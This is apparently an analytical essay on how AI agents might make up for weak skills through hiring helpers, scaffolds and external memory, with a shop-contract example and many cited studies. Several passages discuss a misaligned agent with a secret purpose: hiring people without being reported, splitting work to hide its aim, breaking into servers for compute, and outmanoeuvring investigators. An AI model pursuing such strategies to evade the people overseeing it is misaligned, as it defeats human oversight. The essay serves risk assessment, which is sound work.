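An AI agent that can't solve a Rubik's Cube can easily hire someone who can. It can make the request in one sentence and see at a glance whether the cube is solved, and the solver doesn't need to know what it is for. Hiring someone to predict what a security team will do next is much harder. The agent has to realise that it needs help, find a person who is good at this, tell sound advice from advice that is confident but wrong, and keep the adviser from reporting it. These tasks largely require persuasion and delegation, so an agent that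 is bad at strategy may also be bad at getting help with it.

Suppose that one in five people who offer such advice is good at it. Following a good adviser works 80% of the time, and following one of the others works 30% of the time. An agent that picks at random succeeds 40% of the time. If it can tell good advisers from bad ones with 75% accuracy, and hires only someone it judges to be good, it succeeds about 51% of the time. With perfect judgment it would reach 80%. Hiring may still help an agent that would succeed less than 40% of the time alone, but most of the possible benefit depends on how well the agent judges advisers.

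People often get round this problem. Someone who knows no law can hire a competent lawyer by checking licences and asking former clients. An agent could do the same, or pay a second expert to assess the first. These methods work best where past results are public and easy to judge. They work much less well for an agent with a secret purpose, because it can't ask former clients whether an adviser helped them deceive a security team, or sue an adviser who takes the money and disappears.

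The agent can protect its secret by giving each person only a small part of the work. A freelancer who opens an account or makes one phone call may never suspect anything. But then someone has to divide up the plan, decide what each person may know and react when one of them asks an awkward question. Under the condition that Tomašev and colleagues set, that job stays with the AI. People hired this way can do physical work, speak for the agent or provide local knowledge, but the agent must still come up with the strategy, which it is bad at.

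Using an expert usually takes less skill than being one, so the difficulty is only partly circular. A mediocre judge of people can hire an excellent negotiator and do better than before. But an agent still needs some skill to get started. The commenter suggests ordinary human social skill, which is plausibly enough for hiring researchers openly with plenty of money. Hiring people for a plan that most of them would report if they understood it probably takes more.

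Getting the money can itself require judgment about people. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter worries about an AI that trades shares so well that it gathers a large part of the world's wealth. Another replies that people would shut down the stock markets before letting one trader become that dominant. A trading AI that couldn't tell when it was alarming people could lose its income just as its wealth became significant.

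Most of these problems disappear if the agent has a willing accomplice who shares its aim or wants to use it for their own. The agent then doesn't have to hide its purpose from the accomplice, and can ask them for a judgment about people whenever it needs one. But the accomplice also gets a say in the plan, and investigators can follow and question them.

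## The view that it depends on whether the skill can be separated

Each of these views may be right about some skills and wrong about others. An agent can easily get someone else to solve a Rubik's Cube for it, but not to predict what an investigator will do. A third view is that the effect of a weakness depends on whether the skill is separable, meaning that the agent can pass the work to another component with a clear request and get back a usable answer. A weakness in a separable skill does the agent little harm, while a weakness in any other skill may limit the whole plan. A simple model shows where the first two views disagree and how much a particular weakness hurts the agent.

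### Chains, prizes and the better of two performers

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, contrasted two ways people's contributions can combine into a public good. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. With a best-shot good, everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides, as when there is a single prize and one winner is enough.

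Suppose that a plan has n steps and that q₁ to qₙ are the agent's chances of success at each. The weakest-link rule puts the plan's chance of success, S, at the smallest of them:

S = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

Under this rule, improving any step except the worst changes nothing. But a plan can also fail at one of its better steps, and the rule ignores this. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, multiplies the numbers instead:

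S = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Kremer's O-ring model is named after the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded when one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned. In the model, q is the average share of a product's value that survives when a worker does a task. A q of 0.95 can mean either a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Halving workers' skill at just two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75%. Kremer also assumes that a firm can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

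The result need not depend on how finely the work is divided. Kremer points out that a waiter's job can count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a q of about 0.99 each.

Dominic Coey's *On Jaggedness* (2026) adds a second performer. In Coey's toy model, an AI has skill a at each task, a person has skill h, and whichever of them is better does the task:

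S = max(a₁, h₁) × max(a₂, h₂) × … × max(aₙ, hₙ)

In this best-available combination, the best component does each step. Coey treats scaffolding as a costly investment that confines the AI to chosen tasks. If scaffolding is cheap enough, output reaches this maximum, and an AI with very uneven skills is still valuable because people do whatever it is bad at. Coey is writing about economic output, but h could just as well be the skill of a tool or another model that helps an agent.

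Coey's formula still multiplies the numbers for each step, so the first view is right that every step has to go well. The second view is right that the number for a weak step can come from a helper instead of the agent. The two views disagree about whether a helper can take over the weak step without taking over anything else.

### A contract with a group of schools

Suppose the agent that runs the stationery shop wants a contract to supply several schools. It has to find out what they buy, build them an ordering page, set a price and negotiate with their buyer. It has a 95% chance of getting each of the first three steps right, but only a 20% chance of negotiating well. A freelance negotiator would succeed 80% of the time.

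| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of getting the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does everything | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2 | 17% |
| The freelancer negotiates | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 | 69% |
| The same, but one hand-over in ten fails | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 62% |
| The freelancer also sets the price, and the hand-over always works | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 36% |

A hand-over might fail because the agent forgets to mention that paper takes five weeks to arrive, and the negotiator promises it in two. The agent loses seven percentage points this way. It loses far more if the buyer keeps offering a longer contract for a discount and wants an immediate answer, because the freelancer then has to both negotiate and set the price, and gets prices right only half the time.

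Even so, hiring the freelancer doubles the agent's chance. Handing over both steps is worthwhile if the freelancer gets prices right more than about 24% of the time. Help with a skill that can't be separated is therefore worth less, but may still be worth having. Coey makes a similar point about messy jobs, where people can only hand over bundles of tasks. The gains stay large if the AI is about equally good at every task in a bundle, but shrink if each bundle mixes tasks it does well with tasks it does badly.

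### What a hand-over requires

How much help an agent can get with a weak skill depends on whether it can delegate the work, whether any available helper has the skill, how much is lost in the hand-over, and who knows when to hand the work over.

Economists have studied the same problem in jobs. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends both on which tasks AI can do and on how costly it is to split tasks off from the job. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance lists three things that can hold tasks together: a need to synchronise actions, knowledge that spills over from one task to another, and results that can only be measured together.

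All three apply to the school contract. The buyer expects an immediate answer, dealing with the paper supplier taught the agent what delivery dates to promise, and if the talks fail, nobody can tell whether the price or the negotiator was at fault. The Center's example is radiology. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but the specialty still pays very well and is hiring at record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases.

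Other gaps are much easier to fill. *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a system using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are detailed surveys of medical research. The system's developers estimated that this work usually takes about 12 work-years. But the system couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data, so it still needed a person. Getting such data is a separable skill, because the request fits in one sentence and the answer is a file.

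Splitting off a step can take more time than leaving it with a poor performer. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that divides a series of steps between a worker and an AI. The worker has to check the AI's output, but if the AI does several steps in a row, only the final result needs a check. In one example, the AI's chances of success at three steps are 95%, 30% and 90%. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives only the last one to the AI, and the work takes 35.4 units of the worker's time. Giving the AI all three takes 15.6 units. The AI gets all three steps right about 26% of the time, so the worker expects to make about four checks, at four units each.

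This works because the worker can recognise a failed run and start another. Negotiation is different, because a buyer will remember a foolish offer. Still, Demirer and colleagues find signs of the same logic in real workflows, where the steps that AI does tend to be adjacent. So the component that performs a step best in isolation may not be the best choice for that step within the whole workflow.

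A model can't borrow a skill that none of its helpers has, even if the skill is perfectly separable, and AI models tend to share weaknesses. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. A system that picks one of their answers could therefore score no higher than 94.8%. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems, but whatever the true rate, such a system can't solve a problem that every model fails. If today's models are all poor strategists because good strategy is hard to reward in training, an agent could consult dozens of them without finding a good one.

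A skilled helper also needs to know the situation. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that AI can change how firms divide work into jobs by reducing the loss of context, even without automating anything. An agent's weak skills could become separable in the same way. If the freelancer could consult the agent about prices during the negotiation, the agent could keep the pricing step, and its chance of getting the contract would rise from 36% towards 69%, even though neither had become more skilled.

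### Knowing when to ask for help

Even if the shop's owner writes a rule that sends every negotiation to the freelancer, an agent that is bad at reading people may not realise that a negotiation has begun. The buyer's first email may only ask in passing how soon the shop could deliver in August, and the agent may answer it itself. If the agent calls the freelancer only half the time, its chance of getting the contract falls from 62% to 39%.

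Judging when help is needed may be the hardest part to get from outside. Setting a price is a single step, but a need for help can come up anywhere in the work. A supervisor watching for it would need the agent's full context and the skill the agent lacks, and would be close to doing the job itself. An agent that consults an adviser only when it is unsure still has to recognize when it should be unsure.

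Experiments with routers, programs that choose which model should answer each question, show how difficult such choices can be. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best fell 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points short of a perfect router, which picks a model with the right answer whenever there is one. Combining ten times as much training data with larger text encoders and more tuning added only 1.24 points on average. The routers mostly learned which models are good in general, so they often missed questions that only a few models could answer. Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of the strengths of each of 15 models and had it choose among them, and it picked the best overall model every time.

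*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that such a gap proves some model has the right answer, but not that any rule could have identified that model in advance. Choosing a helper by kind of task is easier. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares 14 models on seven kinds of task in three languages and attributes most of the gap to the kind of task, which a fixed rule can take into account. But Lu and colleagues found that routers fell well short even within a single field such as mathematics.

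Agents also judge their own limits poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each job was chosen so that the model had an even chance of being able to do it. Every model overestimated its chances, even after several failures, although some learned to turn down more jobs and earned more. The models' decisions made sense given their inflated estimates. Barkan and colleagues think this overconfidence limits the current danger from several kinds of misaligned AI, but warn that models' judgment of their own abilities could improve quickly.

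Reviewing finished work doesn't solve the problem either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents judge work by agents built on the same model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro estimated an average 77% chance of success, but only 22% of the work succeeded. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced the share of failed work they confidently approved from 72% to 45% across the models.

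Some models don't ask for help even when there is no penalty for asking. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, offered nine small and medium-sized models an expert whose answers were always correct. Depending on the model and the task, the models answered 19% to 96% of questions without consulting the expert. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a sentence of doubt or confidence into a model's reasoning. Doubt raised the rate of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But the models switched to a tool on the right questions only about two percentage points more often than if they had switched at random.

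People who use AI can make similar mistakes. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), they may give a model work it does unreliably and withhold work it does well. A human accomplice could therefore also misjudge when the agent needs help.

However, training can improve such decisions. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained a small model to decide when to call stronger models and other tools. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, compared with GPT-5's 35.1%, and was far more efficient. Without such training, GPT-5 mostly called a smaller version of itself, and a small Qwen model relied heavily on GPT-5. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent by comparing its stated confidence with its results. The agent became better at predicting which tasks it would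 fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

Both methods use tasks with clear outcomes. It would be much harder to train the shop's agent to recognise the email that opens a negotiation, because the contract may fall through months later for an unrelated reason.

### Choosing a plan that avoids the weakness

The steps within a plan combine like links in a chain, but an agent with several possible plans needs only one that works. If it can pick the best one, its chance of success is:

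S = the largest value of q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ among its plans

Suppose another group of schools awards its contract by sealed bids, without negotiation. The bid takes ten steps, and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of winning this contract is about 60%, more than three times its chance of winning the other contract by negotiating alone.

Kremer gives the example of McDonald's, which couldn't buy good enough beef in Russia and wasn't allowed to import it, so it arranged its own production. He adds that when a firm does more of the work itself, it has more steps that can fail. Coey expects people to build new sequences of tasks made up entirely of things AI does well.

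An AI agent that needs computing power but is bad at persuasion might break into servers instead of persuading a provider with a made-up story. It can't avoid every weakness this way, because if people are trying to stop it, almost every plan requires it to predict what they will do.

To choose well, the agent must also estimate its own weaknesses accurately. An agent that puts its chance of negotiating well at 90% will put its chance of getting the first contract at 77%. It will then choose that contract over the sealed bid, although its real chance of getting the contract is 17%.

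### Linked failures and active opponents

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which is often false. An agent that misjudges the buyer may set the wrong price for the same reason. For an agent working alone, this makes little difference to the main conclusion. Its chance of getting the school contract is between 5% and 20%, no matter how its failures at the four steps are linked. It reaches 20%, the answer from the minimum rule, only if the other steps never fail when the negotiation succeeds.

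Linked failures matter more when the agent relies on a backup, such as the second pilot Kremer mentions, because a backup that fails in the same situations as the agent adds nothing. Chen's results suggest that AI models often fail together, which also makes it less useful to have them vote or check one another.

Opponents can also lower the agent's chance of success. In the product model, halving the chance of success at any one step halves the plan's chance. Opponents can therefore target whichever step is easiest to disrupt, even if it doesn't rely on the agent's weakest skill. That may be a hand-over, where they can intercept messages or question the helper. Borrowing a skill strengthens a weak step but adds a hand-over that opponents can attack.

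But if the agent can choose among plans, its opponents also have a weakest-link problem. Blocking nine of its ten plans achieves little if the agent knows the tenth works just as well.

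## Whether scaffolds add skills or bring out ones the model has

The agent's 20% chance of negotiating well, which the calculation for the school contract treated as fixed, depends on the scaffold. A better prompt might raise it to 35%, while the freelance negotiator raises it to 80%. If a prompt is enough, the model could already negotiate better than the first measurement showed. An agent that needs the freelancer still runs on a model that negotiates badly, and it loses the skill if people cut off its access to the freelancer.

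Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. A scaffold can do this just by prompting the same model in new roles, such as planner, worker and critic. To add an ability, the scaffold has to include a component with a skill the model lacks.

### Swapping in the same model

One way to tell whether a scaffold adds skills or brings out existing ones is to replace each outside component with another call to the same model, keeping the information and total computation the same. Any gain that remains came from the model, and the rest came from the component. In the shop, another instance of the model would replace the freelancer, with the same emails to read and as much time to think. If it succeeds 35% of the time, 15 of the 60 percentage points that the freelancer added were within the model's reach, and the other 45 came from the freelancer.

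Written instructions complicate the test because they can contain skill too. An expert's negotiating manual contains a lot of expertise, unlike a prompt that asks the model to consider what the buyer wants. So the swap also has to replace the author of the instructions with the model itself.

Some tools both add a skill and bring out one the model already has. A code interpreter, for example, runs programs exactly, which a model can't reliably do by itself. It also reports which of the model's programs crash, and this may bring out the model's existing skill at fixing them.

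Researchers mostly compare scaffolds to find out which works best, not to run this test. Their experiments still show a good deal about where a gain came from if it is clear what changed between scaffolds.

### Gains measured in training compute

The first broad attempt to measure such gains dates from the time of GPT-4. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training. These included tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training on special data. A ten-point gain in mathematics is hard to compare with a ten-point gain in general knowledge, so they converted both into a compute-equivalent gain, or CEG:

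1. Train a model with an amount of computation C and measure its score, p.
2. Add the technique and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that reaches p* without the technique.

CEG = C′ / C

A CEG of 5 means that the improved model does as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the computation. One such improvement is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a scaffold that has a model write several versions of a program, test them, reflect on the failures and continue from the most promising version. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a set of programming problems. GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so the CEG was more than 10. But LATS used about 80 times as much computation per answer, because it tries five candidates at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each.

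The last column of this table applies the swap test to four of the techniques:

| Technique | CEG | Computation per answer | Where the gain probably came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic, none on translation | Unchanged | Mostly the tools |
| Chain of thought, prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | Up to 10 times | The model |
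| LATS | Over 10 on programming | About 80 times | The model, with help from running its programs |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | About 200 times | The model, after extra training to judge answers |

Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The table shows large gains from both adding skills and eliciting them, and the CEG doesn't distinguish the two. Toolformer could use a translation system but got no better at translating, so connecting a model to a skilled component doesn't guarantee that the system gains the skill.

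The measure also fails where scaffolds may add the most. If a plain model can't do a task at all, such as running a chemistry experiment with a robot, no amount of extra training gives a figure for C′, so Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for many agents. When extra training barely helps on a benchmark, even a modest improvement corresponds to a very large CEG. One of their estimates for a mathematics benchmark was 1.2 million, and they considered some of these figures implausible. They took their data from other researchers' papers, which tend to report the most favorable comparisons, and had little confidence in any single estimate.

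### From large gains to small ones

Later measurements compare one agent with another, which avoids the problem of a plain model that can't do the task. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report compares the best scaffolds by outside developers with ReAct, which does little more than run the basic action loop, on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with ReAct. Until then, even the newest model in a simple loop had not matched the previous generation's best agent.

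In its most recent tests, AISI saw signs that this gap was closing but couldn't tell why. Scaffolds might matter less as models improve, scores might be approaching the benchmark's maximum, or developers might need time to adapt their scaffolds to each new model.

Figures from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, suggest that the benchmark's maximum only partly explains why scaffolds help newer models less. Depending on the scaffold, scores on such software tasks ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2% to 77.6% with the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Moving from the worst scaffold to the best removed 30% of the older model's failures but only 16% of the newer models', so the gain shrank even relative to the room for improvement. The comparison is rough, though, because the survey covers twice as many scaffolds for the older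 model.

In February 2026, METR tested whether its own simple scaffolds were making models look less capable than they are. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. In Triframe, which is METR's scaffold, one instance of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate them. METR then recalculated the time horizons many times on random samples of the results. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

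Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because their developers built them for work with a person who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. In one run in Claude Code, which prompts the model to keep a to-do list, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget barely changed its horizon.

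Results for newer models are similar. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026) compared seven models in three scaffolds on 45 especially hard tasks, and no scaffold consistently did best. On a larger set of 447 tasks, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent scored within two percentage points of each other on average.

All of these scaffolds let the model use a computer, so their similar scores suggest that once a model can run programs and see what they do, further prompts and roles bring out little more on software tasks. They don't show that a model needs no scaffold. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), an elaborate scaffold hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the somewhat stronger DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 more, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 with it and 33.7 with a simple one. This may be because very weak models can't use an elaborate scaffold and strong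 ones don't need it.

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports a ten-model comparison in which this gain shrank when agents repaired known problems but grew when they did open-ended work on a whole code repository. A long strategic campaign is more like the open-ended work, so the convergence on SWE-bench may be a poor guide to such campaigns.

### Changing the roles and the tools

If a comparison changes a model's roles and its tools at the same time, it can't separate eliciting from adding. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran into this problem with an otherwise careful design. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that may require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 139 questions in each of three scaffolds:

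- ReAct, the simple loop.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which one instance plans, another acts and a third decides whether the answer is good enough.
- Planner-then-executor, in which one instance writes a plan without using tools and another carries it out.

The same model played every role. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 percentage points. But ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor, so the gap could come from the roles, the tools or both. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, which makes the comparison between them much cleaner:

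| Correct on the harder questions | ReAct, with other tools | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

When the tools were the same, rearranging the roles changed the results by 1 to 4 points for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5, by 11 for Gemini and by 26 for Haiku, the weakest model. Haiku did worse with its own plan than in the simple loop.

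These figures leave out attempts cut short by a software fault that affected only Anthropic's models in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out may overstate the planning scaffolds' scores if the fault was more common on hard questions. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which may have made the planning roles look more useful than they would be with a model that plans as it reasons.

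Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but rejected this because Opus had the largest gap between scaffolds. However, that comparison included ReAct, and Opus had the smallest gap between the two scaffolds with equal tools.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, varied five components separately: tool use, a planning prompt, structured memory, structured reasoning and reflection after each step. Five components that can each be on or off give 2⁵, or 32, combinations, and Liu tested them all. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and the main task was HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several facts. Liu then calculated each component's average effect on the score across all the combinations of the others, known as its Shapley value:

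| Component | Questions needing several facts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning prompt | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Tool use accounted for 70% of the components' total effect on HotpotQA, counting both gains and losses. Adding the other four components lowered the agent's average score over ten runs from 0.233 with tools alone to 0.177. In mathematics, the agent got 43% right with tools, reasoning and reflection, but 24% with all five components.

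The result is weaker evidence than it looks that tools add ability and roles bring out little, because the tool component also contained the command for submitting an answer. Some of that component's apparent value may have come from letting the model submit what it already knew. The planning component was a short prompt, and the agent had only four steps to use it, so the result has little bearing on specialised planning programs or long projects.

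The harm faded in stronger models. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.369 with tools alone, 0.372 with all five components and 0.441 with the best combination. Adding the other four components to tools barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's score, which went from 0.396 to 0.398.

*Harness-Zero* (2026) comes closest to the swap test, because in one experiment the same model both did the work and reviewed each step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 33.0% of the tasks in a simple scaffold and 32.3% with the reviewer, so reviewing alone brought out no extra skill. Giving the reviewer a set of evolved guidance raised the figure to 57.0%. The weakest model tested, a small Qwen model, replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed and made the results worse. An agent that is bad at judging people could likewise make its judgments worse by reviewing them.

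### Skill that someone else has written down

*Harness-Zero* gives guidance to a weak model's reviewer. If a better strategist than the model wrote that guidance, the gain from it would be skill added by the scaffold, even though every call went to the same model.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested this on theory of mind, a skill close to strategy. Stronger AI models built 72 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which scored about 0.49 out of 1 on theory-of-mind tasks without one. All 72 helped, raising its average score to about 0.76. The best reached 0.912, close to the 0.939 of a scaffold based on human ideas about theory of mind. The builder's ability and effort affected scores more than the platform it worked on, as one would expect if the builder was supplying the skill.

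In effect, the builder works out the structure of the problem once and writes a rulebook like the one in Searle's Chinese room. The weaker model follows the rulebook and handles what is left. An agent could therefore keep some of a stronger model's skill after losing access to that model. The builder can prepare for test questions because the same kinds recur, but an investigator who learns what the rulebook covers can do something it doesn't cover.

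In the opposite case, a weakness appears only under one scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five, and only 52 by all five. This suggests that the model could solve 37 problems that its best scaffold missed. Some of these may be luck, since a scaffold that solves a problem 40% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Either way, the ability was partly there, and an assessor who used one scaffold once would have underestimated it.

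But elicitation can improve a model's performance only so much. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a scaffold with planning and self-checking roughly doubled weaker models' success on the easiest level of a set of computer tasks, while the hardest levels remained difficult even for stronger models.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

METR's near-tie seems at first to conflict with work suggesting that scaffolds matter as much as models. In a 2026 post, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in several scaffolds and records accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They compare this to two years of progress in running models efficiently, with prices falling roughly tenfold each year.

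Gundlach and colleagues also found that cost and choice of benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy. Adding which scaffold was used improved the explanation more than adding which model was used. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. The researchers tried to deal with this by accounting for the benchmark first.

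Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compare specialised scaffolds with a generalist one that makes the model write Python code for every action. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one set of software tasks from the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a software scaffold and 34% in the generalist one. METR, by contrast, compared scaffolds that already worked well. A poor scaffold can hide half of what a model can do, though replacing one good scaffold with another may change nothing. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a simpler problem, in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% or 73.4% depending on how completely the testers had connected it to the benchmark.

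How much scaffolds seem to matter also depends on the range of models compared. Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds often matter more than models on long tasks. In their comparison, six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in a standard scaffold, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. They limit the argument to models of comparable ability, and a wider range would change the result. The survey of agent design reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Scaffolds can therefore explain most of the difference between this month's leading agents even if better models explain most of the progress since 2024.

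Some of the largest effects of scaffolds are on efficiency rather than accuracy. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work, the choice among three scaffolds affected quality modestly and running time substantially. A more efficient agent has no new skill, but it can make more attempts in the same time, which helps it most where failures go unnoticed.

Specialised scaffolds often beat general ones because their developers have built knowledge of the task into them. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such scaffolds may fit a benchmark too closely to be useful elsewhere. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) separates this built-in knowledge from general aids such as a file system. It reports that in earlier experiments comparing two forms of scaffold, better models and more reasoning often made a bigger difference than which scaffold was used. A company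 could build a specialised scaffold for negotiating school contracts, but an agent facing an unfamiliar investigator would have to do without one or write its own.

Developers now train models to do what scaffolds once did. Chain of thought was a prompting technique in 2023, but AISI describes newer models that reason step by step and break problems down by themselves. A planning prompt adds little to a model that already plans. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts that scaffold parts that make up for a model's weaknesses will become unnecessary, while parts that manage its limited input may last. Zhang and colleagues are more doubtful, pointing out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved.

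Training can also make a model work better in one scaffold than in others. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's own scaffold than in a general one. Two open models also improved in Anthropic's scaffold, possibly because their developers had trained them to work with it. This counts as elicitation under the swap test, because the model already has the skill and the familiar scaffold brings it out.

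### From software tasks to opponents

None of these scaffold comparisons tests strategy against an opponent who is trying to make the agent fail. The finding most likely to apply to strategic tasks is that a single scaffold can badly understate a model's ability. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 can lose half its software score in an unsuitable scaffold, a poor result in a negotiation test may also be due to the scaffold. Assessors have to allow for that possibility, and for better scaffolds that appear after the test.

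AISI's persuasion research gives some direct evidence that elicitation works for a strategic skill. Specialised prompting made models more persuasive, and the most effective prompt had them fill the conversation with factual claims, many of them less accurate than usual. Extra training for persuasion increased persuasiveness more than making a model larger did, and it let small open models rival bigger ones. So a model that seems unpersuasive in its usual role may only need different instructions or a little training. But keeping up a false story for months with a suspicious investigator is much harder than persuading someone in a conversation, and a prompt that makes a model less accurate could make it easier to catch.

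Gains from search are less likely to carry over. LATS works because the agent can try dozens of programs, see which fail and discard them. The shop's agent can draft 40 replies to the school buyer, but it can send only one. To choose well, it has to predict how the buyer will react, and that is the skill it lacks. A simulated buyer would help only if it behaved like the real one. If the same model played the buyer, the simulation would reproduce the agent's misunderstandings.

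Tools help with strategic decisions that depend on facts or calculation, such as the shop's calendar order, but not with telling whether a buyer is bluffing. Even a useful aid may backfire against an opponent. When a to-do list keeps Opus 4.5 working through a poor plan, the model fails one software task, but an agent that keeps following its plan after investigators have changed theirs may get caught.

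## Whether external memory can replace learning

An agent that keeps following its plan after investigators have changed theirs has failed to learn from experience. It can use a notes file to look up next week what happened this week, but its weights and judgment stay the same. How much that matters depends on what the agent needs its memory for.

Storing a fact, recalling it at the right moment and improving through experience are separate abilities. An agent that runs a shop stores a fact when it writes down that the paper supplier took five weeks to deliver. It recalls the fact if, when a school later wants paper within two weeks, the note is in its input and it realises that the note applies. It has improved through experience if, after a year of late deliveries, it judges unfamiliar suppliers better than it did at the start, even without its notes.

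Researchers call this kind of improvement after training "continual learning". *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says the field largely treats it as a problem of managing context, or choosing what goes into the model's input. That approach works only if good storage and recall can substitute for changing the model.

### What notes, retrieval and summaries lose

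An agent's notes file contains only what the agent expected to matter later. If the agent didn't record in May that a school's buyer had begun to answer more slowly, it can't look this up in August, when the buyer turns out to have been talking to a rival.

A retrieval system keeps a much larger store. It compares the entries with the current situation, much as Drexler's search program would match tasks to services, and adds to the model's input the few that are closest in meaning. The search can miss a useful entry that doesn't resemble the situation on the surface. Suppose the school's buyer is stalling and says the budget isn't final yet. The most useful record may be of a hotel manager who stalled by saying they had to "ask a partner", but the search will probably return notes on school budgets.

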